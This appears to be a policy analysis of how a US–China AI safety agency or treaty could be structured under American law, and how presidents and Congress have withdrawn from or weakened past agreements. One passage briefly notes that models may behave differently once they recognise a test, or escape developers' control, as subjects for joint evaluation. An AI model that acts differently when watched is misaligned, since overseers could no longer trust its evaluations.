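There is a lot of historical support for the argument that international agreements move too slowly to regulate AI. The United States took more than ten years to bring a voluntary nuclear inspection protocol into force. If a regulator defined dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, developers could easily learn within a year to build equally dangerous models with much less.

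The usual reply is that governments can leave the details to rules that are easier to change than a treaty, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. After Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in England in March 2018, member countries added the Novichok family to the convention's list of banned chemicals through a simplified procedure rather than a formal amendment. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. That is fast for diplomacy, but it would be far too slow for a list of dangerous AI capabilities.

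Faster procedures also make the sovereignty problem worse. If an agency can change its rules in a month, senators can't review each change. A federal appeals court resisted a similar arrangement in 2006, when it held that American courts could not enforce as law a pesticide decision that members of the ozone treaty had made after the United States joined. One reason was that letting an international body make such law would raise serious constitutional problems.

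A domestic regulator could solve much of this. The international agency would recommend new tests or thresholds, and an American official, acting under a law passed by Congress, would quickly decide whether to adopt them. The United States would keep control, but its rules could differ from China's whenever the official rejected a recommendation. This arrangement would also require a federal AI regulator, which the United States doesn't have. Congress has moved slowly on AI too, so speed is a weaker reason to prefer national rules than critics suggest.

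### Talking to Beijing anyway

Trump denounced global control of AI on 22 September 2026, and within four days his White House announced a dialogue with Beijing about AI risks. The two positions are mostly compatible, because in talks between two governments each can refuse anything it dislikes, and no outside official makes a decision. In his speech to the Security Council, Kratsios rejected global governance but praised the "cooperation of statesmen". The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* approvingly took that speech to mean that the UN would never dictate American AI policy, and a dialogue with Xi doesn't give the UN that power.

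The administration does accept some international bodies and some forms of verification. Trump chairs the Board of Peace. In September 2025, one day before Kratsios's speech, he proposed using AI to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons (dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*) and said he hoped the UN could help. He seems to object much less to international authority when he leads it or when it restrains other people's weapons.

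| Form of joint body | Fit with the administration's position |
|---|---|
| Regular talks and an incident channel | Good: both governments have already agreed to this |
| Two-country commission with a small staff and no power over companies | Plausible: each side keeps a veto, and Trump could call it his deal with Xi |
| Voluntary declaration open to many countries | Mixed: the United States endorsed the one in New Delhi but not the Paris Call |
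| Two-country agency that inspects data centres or caps training | Poor: it would restrain American companies |
| UN agency whose members vote on rules | None |

The US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission of 1972 is a good model for the two-country commission because it couldn't outvote either government. An AI version might begin by comparing tests for whether a model could help terrorists, since preventing attacks by third parties is easier to reconcile with "whoever wins with AI wins" than slowing American laboratories is.

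The White House prefers two-country arrangements, but the Wolf Amendment restricts bilateral work with China by Kratsios's office. An agency with ten members would probably avoid that restriction, but it would be much more like the global governance that Kratsios rejects.

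## How a later president or Congress can undo an agreement

A president who takes office in January 2029 could probably withdraw the United States from a joint agency without Congress's consent. This is true of every form of agreement, including a treaty that 67 senators had approved. Congress could also undermine the agreement while the president still supported it, mainly by withholding money or passing new sanctions.

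### Who decides to leave

The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. Under international law, a head of state can withdraw a country from an agreement if the agreement permits it and the government follows the required steps, such as giving a year's notice. Under American law, the rules for withdrawal depend on the form of the agreement.

| Form | Who can take the United States out | What is unsettled |
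|---|---|---|
| Nonbinding arrangement | The president, at any time | Very little |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, after any notice the agreement requires | Very little |
| Congressional-executive agreement | In practice, the president | Whether he needs Congress, especially on subjects such as trade that the Constitution assigns to it |
| Senate-approved treaty | In practice, the president | Whether he needs Congress or the Senate, and whether they can forbid him to leave |

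The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) explains that presidents and Congress usually ended treaties together in the nineteenth century. In 1846 Congress authorised the president to end an agreement with Britain over the Oregon Territory, and Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that the president had a duty to conform to Congress's decision. Presidents began ending treaties alone in 1899, and this became normal over the twentieth century.

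The main court case arose from an earlier deal with Beijing. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would recognise the People's Republic of China and end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled that Carter couldn't end the treaty alone, and an appeals court ruled that he could. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices thought politicians should settle the question. Justice Lewis Powell voted to dismiss on the narrower ground that Congress had taken no formal action against Carter's decision. If it had, Powell wrote, "it would be the duty of this Court to resolve the issue".

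Dennis Kucinich and about thirty other House members brought a similar suit in 2002, after George W. Bush had given notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and a federal judge dismissed that case too. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether a president acting alone may withdraw from a treaty.

Most scholars think a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval. The American Law Institute's 2018 guide takes this view, provided that international law permits the withdrawal and that neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a law limits it. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disagrees. His *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* proposes a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement would normally require about as much participation by Congress as joining it. This principle would give a joint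 agency real protection, but it conflicts with more than a century of practice. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) calls it compelling but untested.

The Justice Department goes further than most scholars and argues that Congress can't limit a president's power to leave a treaty at all. It first took this position publicly in 2020, over the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. Congress had required 120 days' warning before the president gave notice of withdrawal. Donald Trump's first administration informed Congress on the day it notified the other members, and the department declared the requirement unconstitutional. Some lawmakers criticised this, but Congress took no formal action.

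Congress can also order the president to withdraw from an agreement. In 1986 it overrode Ronald Reagan's veto of a South Africa sanctions bill that required his administration to end a tax treaty and an air services agreement with that country, and the administration complied. Congress could try the same with an AI agreement, but it would need two-thirds of each house if the president vetoed the bill.

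### The laws that remain

Leaving an agreement doesn't repeal the American laws that carry it out. The Congressional Research Service notes that if a president left NATO, existing laws on matters such as visas for NATO staff would remain in force until Congress changed them. Congress can also replace part of what a president gives up. After Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons.

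A law that required American developers to report large training runs would stay in force if the United States left the joint agency, unless Congress had made the law depend on membership. Opponents would usually need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it. A president who disliked the law could still enforce it weakly, as Trump did with the TikTok ban.

Conversely, Congress could repeal the reporting law while the United States was still a member. When a treaty and a statute conflict, American courts follow the more recent one, so developers could stop reporting. The United States would then be breaking its promise to China.

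### The Paris climate agreement

The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, each time on a president's decision. Barack Obama's administration treated it as an executive agreement and never asked the Senate to approve it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2016 | Obama's administration accepts the agreement |
| June 2017 | Trump announces that the United States will leave |
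| 4 November 2019 | His administration gives formal notice |
| 4 November 2020 | The first exit takes effect |
| 20 January 2021 | Joe Biden accepts the agreement again on his first day in office |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States is a member again |
| 27 January 2025 | Trump's second administration gives notice |
| 27 January 2026 | The second exit takes effect |

The earlier dates come from the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The last two come from the United Nations' official notice of the second exit, *United States of America* (2025).

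The Paris Agreement's terms delayed Trump's first exit. A member can't give notice until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and must then wait another year. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2020) confirms that these terms kept Trump from giving formal notice for more than two years after his announcement. His exit took effect the day after the 2020 election, which he lost, so the United States was out for only 107 days. By 2025 the three years had passed, so Trump only had to wait the one year after giving notice.

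The delay kept the United States formally in the agreement for most of Trump's first term, but he repealed climate rules at home during that time. The agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target, so he could do this without clearly breaking it. A cap on AI training would be harder to quietly ignore, at least if China could see what American companies were doing.

### The Iran nuclear deal

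In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration treated the deal as a nonbinding political commitment, and opponents in Congress attacked it before it was concluded.

In March 2015, Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators sent Iran's leaders an open letter explaining that a nuclear deal made without a vote in Congress would be a "mere executive agreement", which the next president could revoke and future Congresses could modify. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that revoking it would violate international law. President Trump nonetheless withdrew from the deal in 2018. The letter had made withdrawal more likely by showing Republican presidential candidates what their party expected of them.

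Congress then voted 98–1 in the Senate and 400–25 in the House for a law that let it review the deal. During the review, Obama could not lift sanctions that Congress had imposed. Lawmakers could block him permanently only by passing a resolution that he was certain to veto. In September 2015, 58 senators supported moving to a vote on one, two short of the 60 needed, so the deal went ahead even though majorities in both houses opposed it.

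The review law therefore let Obama proceed with only minority support in Congress, but it did not give the deal congressional approval, which could have protected it later. The law also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was justified. Trump refused to certify this in October 2017. Congress could then have restored sanctions through a fast procedure, but it did not.

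Trump left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. He didn't need to give notice. Congress had never repealed the sanctions laws and Obama had only waived them, so Trump could restore the sanctions by no longer issuing waivers. They returned in two stages, that August and November. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* concludes that American law allows the president and Congress to restore sanctions like these even if doing so breaks international law. Iran began exceeding the limits about a year after Trump left the deal.

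Approval by Congress would have helped somewhat. If Congress had repealed the sanctions, Trump would have needed another legal basis to restore them. But he could probably have used his emergency economic powers, so a repeal would not have stopped him for long.

### Damage from outside an agreement

Lawmakers can also make an agreement less valuable to the other side without changing its text. In December 2016 Congress extended an existing Iran sanctions law for ten years, by 99–0 in the Senate and 419–1 in the House. Obama considered the extension unnecessary and let it become law without his signature. Iran called it a breach of the nuclear deal. Congress had also tightened visa rules for people who had visited Iran, which worried Europeans who hoped to do business there. In 2017 it added sanctions on Iran's missile programme. American officials could argue that each measure was compatible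 with the deal, but together the measures reduced what Iran got from it.

Congress hindered an earlier nuclear agreement by restricting its funding. In October 1994 the Clinton administration made a deal in which North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for reactors and fuel oil. Republicans won both houses of Congress the next month. They limited the money for the oil and attached conditions to it, and shipments often arrived late. North Korea complained, but it was also secretly working on uranium enrichment. The agreement collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about this work in 2002. The late oil was at most a secondary cause of the collapse, though it gave North Korea a real grievance.

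Congress could easily damage an AI agreement without necessarily breaking it. It could tighten chip controls a week after the agency opened, or forbid the Commerce Department's model testers from working with the agency. Beijing might then conclude that it had accepted inspections in return for worse treatment.

### The World Health Organization

US membership of the World Health Organization (WHO) is the best test of how an agreement that Congress approved by ordinary law can be undone. The WHO's constitution has no clause on withdrawal, so Congress used its 1948 approval of membership to reserve a right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the United States paid its dues in full for the current financial year. The other members accepted this. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* points out that no other member has such a right.

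The one-year notice period for leaving the WHO saved American membership once. Trump gave notice in 2020, but Biden cancelled it before the period ended. Trump gave notice again on 22 January 2025, with four years in office ahead of him, and immediately stopped US payments to the WHO. HHS, the US health department, announced in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) that the exit was complete exactly one year after the second notice.

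The WHO has not accepted this. Its website describes the American notice as pending before its governing bodies. Just Security argues that the United States is still legally a member because paying its dues was a condition of leaving. The country owes at least $133 million according to Just Security, and about $280 million according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. In May 2026 a committee of member countries agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the debt remains, which implies that the United States can still vote until then.

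The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* finds that the 1948 law clearly lets the United States leave but doesn't establish whether the president can make that decision without Congress.

None of this has kept the United States involved in the WHO. Its officials have stopped taking part, and the loss of American money forced the WHO to cut its planned budget by 21 per cent and lay off nearly a quarter of its staff. A joint AI agency might depend on two governments for almost all its money, so it would suffer much more if one of them stopped paying. A legal finding that the United States was still a member would not restore the funding for the agency's inspectors.

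### Sixty-six bodies in one order

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, after a review of American memberships that he had started eleven months earlier. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it, covering subjects from climate change to cotton.

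The order treated three bodies on the list alike, although the United States had joined them by very different routes. The Senate approved the UN climate convention without opposition in 1992. Congress authorised membership in an international centre for preserving cultural property in 1970. The United States joined the International Solar Alliance in 2021 without any vote.

Legal form still had some effect on timing. The order defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits, so it was unclear at first whether Trump would formally leave the climate convention. He gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives the effective date as 27 February 2027. But the United States was already acting much like a non-member. In 2025 it skipped key meetings and failed to submit a compulsory emissions report,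 according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*.

In his first term, Trump left the Paris Agreement, which the Senate had not approved, but stayed in the climate convention, which it had. In his second term, he decided to leave both. Senate approval may therefore have kept the United States in the convention a few years longer. But the convention also required much less of the United States than the Paris Agreement did, so he had less reason to leave it.

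The review and the withdrawals are continuing. On 28 September, two days after the White House announced its AI dialogue with Beijing, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which it had joined in 2000. The Chinese news site ifeng reported this, citing the Associated Press.

The January order did not include the IAEA or the International Civil Aviation Organization, two of the usual models for an AI agency. Both do things the administration wants done, such as inspecting nuclear sites in other countries and keeping air travel safe. An AI agency would be more likely to survive if American officials and companies also relied on it.

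### Whether treaties last longer

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), the legal scholar Julian Nyarko tested whether an agreement's form affects how long it lasts, using far more agreements than the cases above. He followed agreements from year to year in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of agreements that bind the United States, and estimated the chance that each would disappear from the list, given that it had lasted so far. This method, called survival analysis, can include agreements that are still in force when the data end.

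Nyarko found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. In any given year, they were less likely to drop off the list. The difference remained after he accounted for several other influences, including which president had made the agreement. He attributes it to the political effort of winning the Senate's consent, which shows other countries that the president's commitment is serious. In *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, a reply to the study, Swaine compares the puzzle to a company selling a kitchen knife for $2,000 when it makes a similar one for $100.

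The study measures durability only indirectly, by how long an agreement stays on the State Department's list, as Koremenos (2019) notes. An agreement can leave the list because a party abandoned it, because it expired on schedule, or because the two governments replaced it with a better one. By this measure, a research agreement that achieved its purpose and expired after five years would look less durable than a treaty that stayed on the list longer but was ignored.

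A bigger problem is that presidents are more likely to send an agreement to the Senate as a treaty when it already has broad support, and that support would make it last anyway. Nyarko could account for influences he could measure, but nobody can fully measure how much politicians wanted each agreement. The finding therefore doesn't show that turning a weakly supported AI agreement into a treaty would make it last. But if 67 senators did vote for a joint agency, that would be good evidence that it had the support it needed.

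Presidents have withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved by wide margins. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88–2 in 1972, and George W. Bush left it in June 2002, after six months' notice, because he wanted to build missile defences. Reagan's INF Treaty on medium-range missiles had almost as much support. Trump gave notice in February 2019 and left that August, mainly because Russia had deployed a missile the treaty banned. He also complained that China, which was not a party, could build as many of these missiles as it liked. His complaint is a reason to include China in an AI agreement from the start, though Russia's violation shows that membership doesn't prevent cheating.

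Some arrangements have lasted without the Senate's approval. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline by executive agreement in 1963 and kept improving it for decades. Both governments said they would keep observing the 1972 freeze on missile launchers after it expired in 1977. The Senate never approved SALT II, but the United States mostly respected its limits until 1986. The Shanghai Communiqué, a nonbinding statement that Richard Nixon made with Beijing in 1972, is still a basis of US-China relations.

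These arrangements lasted because both sides still found them useful and the burdens were modest. The AI incident channel could survive for the same reasons. A strict cap on training would be harder to sustain, because companies that wanted to train larger models would lobby each new president to withdraw from it.

### Rules that could slow a president down

A notice period works best when a presidential election falls within it. The one-year notice period for leaving the WHO included an election when the US gave notice in 2020, but not when it did so in 2025. A president who gives notice in his first week can complete any one-year exit with three years left in his term, so only a much longer period would reliably give voters a say. Few presidents would accept that for an AI agreement, because the agreement could become dangerously outdated before the notice expired.

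Congress tried a stronger restriction for NATO in December 2023, passing a law that forbids the president to suspend or end US membership without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also bars federal spending on an unauthorised exit and requires 180 days' notice to congressional committees. Its main sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who is now Trump's secretary of state. It appears to be the first law to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty.

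No court has ruled on the NATO law or any other law limiting withdrawal. If a president ignored it, judges would have better reasons to take the case than they had in *Goldwater*, because Congress has now taken the formal action that Powell found missing. The Supreme Court also held in 2012 that judges can decide whether a law unconstitutionally interferes with the president's power over foreign affairs. A president who defied the law would be in the weakest of the three positions Justice Jackson described in *Youngstown*. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (Taheran, 2023) suggests this by using Jackson's phrase "lowest ebb" in its title. The president would have to show that the Constitution gives him alone the power to withdraw from treaties. The Supreme Court accepted a similar claim in 2015 about recognising foreign governments, so he might win.

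Finding someone who could sue might be harder. A plaintiff must show a concrete personal injury, and courts rarely accept that individual members of Congress have suffered one when a president bypasses Congress as a whole. A lawsuit authorised by the full House or Senate would have a better chance. An early Senate version of the NATO law included a procedure for authorising such a lawsuit, but negotiators removed it from the final text.

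Congress could put a similar restriction, including the right to sue, in a law founding a joint agency, or the Senate could write one into its consent to a treaty. This would make a sudden exit riskier for a president. But while judges could order the United States to remain a member, they would be very reluctant to order a president to send delegates, share warnings or let Chinese inspectors into a data centre that he had declared vital to national security.

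Duties written into ordinary statute are probably the hardest part of an agreement to undo, because a president can't cancel them by withdrawing from the agreement. If Congress required a licence for very large training runs, companies would still need one after the United States left the agency. Companies that ignored the rule could face lawsuits, or enforcement under a stricter president later. Many senators would resist such a law because it could leave American companies under limits that no longer applied to Chinese ones. They would probably demand a clause that ended the limits if either country left.

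An exit need not be permanent either. Nevitt and Patel argue that the Senate's 1992 consent to the climate convention is still valid, and that a new president could use it in 2029 to rejoin without another vote. They estimate that the United States could be back in both the convention and the Paris Agreement within 120 days. Courts haven't tested this argument, and Congress could cancel the old consent by law. If the argument is right, supporters of an AI treaty would need to win the two-thirds Senate vote only once. But China would be dealing with a partner that could leave and rejoin every four years.

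## What the United States could offer and whether Beijing could rely on it

If a president can take the United States out of any joint agency, Chinese leaders have an obvious reason to doubt an American invitation to found one. A pessimist could turn that doubt into an argument:

1. A useful agency needs binding duties.
2. Binding duties need Congress.
3. Congress won't approve them in an agreement with China.
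4. A president can make promises alone, but he or his successor can withdraw them.
5. So Washington can't make a founding offer that Beijing would believe.

The argument is roughly right about an agency that would cap training or inspect data centres, but it is much weaker against one that would exchange warnings and testing methods, because all four of its premises are too broad.

### Useful work without binding duties

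Some of the work a joint agency might do would be useful even if neither government were obliged to do it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said at a Brookings Institution discussion in October that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding restraints on both sides. He mentioned evaluating the risk that developers lose control of a model, and testing models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. Americans would also be slightly safer if a Chinese laboratory got better at either.

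Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which each side would pass on limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and build from there. But a government whose own laboratory has just lost control of a model may prefer to hide the incident. A binding duty to report would help officials who wanted to disclose it persuade their superiors, though it wouldn't make a secretive government honest.

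Neither the United States nor China would want to rely on a statement of intent for a cap on AI training, because each would lose by holding back alone.

### Which duties need Congress

A president could use a sole executive agreement to promise Beijing that the US government will report every serious AI incident it learns about. But the president would need Congress to require companies to report their incidents to the government.

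The US government currently depends heavily on companies' voluntary cooperation to test AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an executive order of June 2026 that encourages developers to give the government certain powerful models up to 30 days before release, so that agencies can assess the models' cyber capabilities. Developers can refuse, and they can also end their testing arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a president promised to share the test results with China, companies could stop participating and leave the government with no results to share.

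### Whether Congress would refuse

Congress has approved agreements with Beijing before. The Senate consented to routine treaties on consulates and taxes in the 1980s. More importantly, Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, as China prepared to join the World Trade Organization. The House voted 237–197 and the Senate 83–15. Until then, Congress had been able to threaten China's trade status every year, and Beijing wanted a law to end that threat.

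Many members of Congress now regret the 2000 vote to grant China permanent normal trade relations, which makes a similar vote harder to win. The law also protected China less than Beijing had hoped, since Donald Trump used other statutes to raise tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. Still, it shows that Congress can approve a lasting arrangement with China and that Chinese leaders have thought an American law worth bargaining for.

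The evidence that Congress would refuse is strongest for strict limits on AI. Scher and colleagues, who support such limits, wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist. At the Brookings discussion, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

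Nobody has yet asked Congress to vote on a measure as modest as requiring companies to report incidents. It is too early to assume that Congress would reject one, since Democrats are taking control of both houses and would need only four Republican senators to pass it.

### What a revocable promise is worth

A later president could withdraw from an agreement made without Senate approval, but that does not by itself make the agreement unreliable. Presidents can in practice withdraw from Senate-approved treaties too, and China can also leave agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles through agreements that either country could leave.

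A simple calculation shows when an unreliable partner is still worth having. Suppose that Beijing would gain B if the United States stayed in the agency and lose L if the United States left after China had done its part, and that Beijing puts the chance of the Americans staying at p. Joining is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L ÷ (B + L).

If an American exit would hurt Beijing three times as much as a lasting agreement would help it, Beijing needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that the United States will stay before it signs. If an exit would do Beijing almost no harm, even a small chance that the United States will stay is enough. Leaders don't decide like this, but the calculation explains why Beijing could believe a president's offer of a hotline but not the same president's offer of a training cap.

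The loss depends largely on whether China can reverse the steps it has taken. China can restart a paused training run, although it will have lost time, but it can't take back the location of a secret military data centre after disclosing it to Washington.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and each also has to win approval at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win this approval a country's win-set. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

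A small win-set makes a deal less likely but can improve the terms for the side that has it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who obviously can't give way may force the other side to. In Putnam's example, Jimmy Carter's negotiators resisted further concessions on the Panama Canal by telling Panama that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators.

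The same case shows how the tactic can go wrong. To get enough votes, Carter's administration had to accept a condition allowing the United States to use force in Panama to reopen the canal, which nearly led Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, to reject the deal. The Senate approved each of the two treaties by 68–32, one vote more than necessary.

Congress helps American negotiators most when they want to refuse a Chinese request. If Beijing asks for Blackwell-class chips in return for cooperation on safety, Scott Bessent can point to the pending defence bill and say that Congress won't allow it, which is far more convincing than presenting the refusal as his own choice.

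Congress makes it harder for American negotiators to make credible promises. Schelling observed that companies benefit from the right to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be held to its debts. An American president negotiating limits on AI is a bit like a company that can't be sued. Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for a government breaking a promise because it can't get the necessary approval at home. A partner who expects this will offer little in return for the promise.

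Domestic politics also constrains China, though this is harder to see. Asia Society notes that the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries cannot direct the security services, the economic planners or the military. A Chinese diplomat could therefore sign an agreement that more powerful parts of the state then ignored. If both governments insist that they have no room to compromise, no deal may satisfy everyone at home.

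For now, the strongest American constraint may be the president himself. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). In Putnam's framework, a chief negotiator can block a deal that his own country would accept.

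### What Beijing has said about American promises

Chinese officials seem to have said little in public about whether they would trust the United States to keep a promise on AI, though they have talked a good deal about other US promises.

Chinese officials' oldest complaint concerns Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, Ronald Reagan's administration said it intended to gradually reduce arms sales to the island. But Congress had passed the Taiwan Relations Act three years earlier, and American officials have generally treated that law as taking precedence over the communiqué. In September 1992, during his re-election campaign, George H. W. Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. Chinese officials still accuse Washington of breaking the communiqué. Beijing has therefore seen a law and an election override a president's nonbinding promise.

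The Chinese government made a similar complaint during the trade war. Its June 2019 white paper, *China's Position on the China-US Economic and Trade Consultations*, accused the United States of going back on its commitments three times. It noted that the two governments had announced in May 2018 that they would not fight a trade war, and that ten days later the White House said it would go ahead with tariffs. American officials gave a different account of 2019, saying that a nearly finished text had contained promises by China to change its laws and that China had deleted them.

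Chinese officials have been warmer about AI. After the September summit, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the key to keeping up the momentum was concrete action to carry out their agreements, Xinhua reported, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan. Xi's remark may express some doubt about American follow-through, though Chinese leaders say similar things after many summits.

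The US rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the leaders holding hands and hugging briefly but reports no settlement over AI chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the relationship.

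China is also developing alternatives. Guo repeated that China wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance. Beijing has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the proposal at the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025. A body with many members could continue if the United States left, so Beijing would lose less by relying on it.

China's behaviour is probably better evidence than these statements. Its AI talks with the Biden administration did not continue after the change of president, but it still agreed to new talks in 2026. This suggests that Chinese leaders expect Washington to be unreliable and will join talks anyway when little is at stake.

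China's reliability is also a problem. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military talks, including a series meant to prevent accidents between the two countries' ships and aircraft, and suspended talks on climate and drugs. A hotline is worth less to Washington if China might switch it off in a crisis.

### Four possible offers

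The table compares four offers that Washington could make. The vote counts assume that every senator votes.

| Offer | Votes needed | US laws engaged | How a president could leave | What Beijing would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinding incident channel with technical exchange | None | Duty to report the arrangement to Congress, export controls, trade secrets law; Wolf Amendment if NASA or the White House science office takes part | The same day | Early warnings, better testing methods and recognition as an equal |
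| Standing commission under a sole executive agreement | None to join; an ordinary appropriation for a budget of its own | The same laws, plus limits on the immunities a president can grant | After any agreed notice | A binding promise to share what the US government knows, and a regular place for complaints |
| Agency authorised by ordinary law | House majority, 60 senators and the president's signature | One new law could cover money, immunities, company duties and an exception to the Wolf Amendment | After notice, but company duties stay until Congress repeals them | Information that American companies must supply, and firmer funding |
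| Treaty body with inspections | 67 senators, then an ordinary law as in the row above | All of these, plus the Fourth Amendment and rules on compensating owners | After notice, but domestic laws stay until Congress repeals them | Access to American data centres, and the broadest political backing |

Washington has already offered an incident channel in outline. Beijing could accept it with little risk because it could end almost all of its contributions within a day. The danger is that the channel stops working without anyone formally closing it. Chinese officials might send a warning and get no answer because the person who used to read the messages has left. Named staff on both sides and regular test messages would help more than a legal text.

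A standing commission could give the arrangement much more continuity, although making the arrangement binding would add only a little legal protection. Asia Society argues that leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process" if agencies cannot follow it up, and that the turnover of senior American officials every four years makes the problem worse. It blames the end of the 2024 talks mainly on their reliance on generalist diplomats and White House staff.

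A commission run by career officials might do better. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, without a Senate vote, on measures to prevent incidents at sea between their navies. Naval officers met to review the agreement in most years, including the tense early 1980s. They shared a practical problem and knew the subject well.

Washington would still have to find and keep the right people for an AI commission. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Neither decision needed approval from Congress, and both would worry Chinese scientists who were unsure whether their American colleagues would keep their jobs.

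**Creating the agency by law** is the smallest offer that would give Beijing something a president can't provide alone. A law could require every large American developer to report serious incidents and let officials pass the reports to the agency. A later president could leave the agency and stop sharing the reports, but companies would still have to file them, and a new administration could resume sharing quickly.

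Beijing would have to accept that Congress can attach conditions, perhaps about Taiwan, and that a hostile president can enforce the law weakly. It would also have to offer something comparable, since American lawmakers would ask what Chinese companies were reporting.

A **treaty body** would in principle give Beijing the most, but it is the option Washington is least likely to be able to deliver, and a broad exemption for military sites would make its inspections much less valuable. A treaty would still have some value as a sign of wide support, but it would need many more Republican votes than an ordinary law, and a president could withdraw from it almost as easily.

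A domestic law passed by Congress would therefore make the agreement much more reliable. Turning the agreement into a treaty would add less reliability and be much harder.

### How drafters handle control and exit

Two papers propose detailed terms for limiting frontier AI, and they take quite different approaches to a member that wants to leave.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some existing models already exceed. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the agreement. It would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. Each could also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits at once, but only for thirty days unless the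 council agreed.

This structure addresses the fear that foreigners would outvote Americans, but it weakens the inspections. A surprise inspection would need the council's consensus, so the country under suspicion could block it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country's intelligence agencies do their own checking. Their proposal would also let inspectors from both countries, present at the data centre, veto medium-sized training runs.

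A related text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the opposite problem. It would create a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, and a simple majority could order an inspection. That would work much better against a country that cheats, but it would also let eight other governments send inspectors to Texas over American objections, and it is hard to imagine 67 senators agreeing to that.

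Scher and colleagues call their text an "agreement", a word that fits any of the binding forms in American law. They expect governments to spread its contents over several agreements. In the United States, at least the cap on training would need Congress to act, because it would apply to private companies and the armed forces.

The clause allowing the council to amend the agreement by consensus would cause particular trouble in the Senate, because an official chosen by the president could then accept new duties for the United States without a vote at home. Senators refused to allow this when they approved the IAEA statute in 1957.

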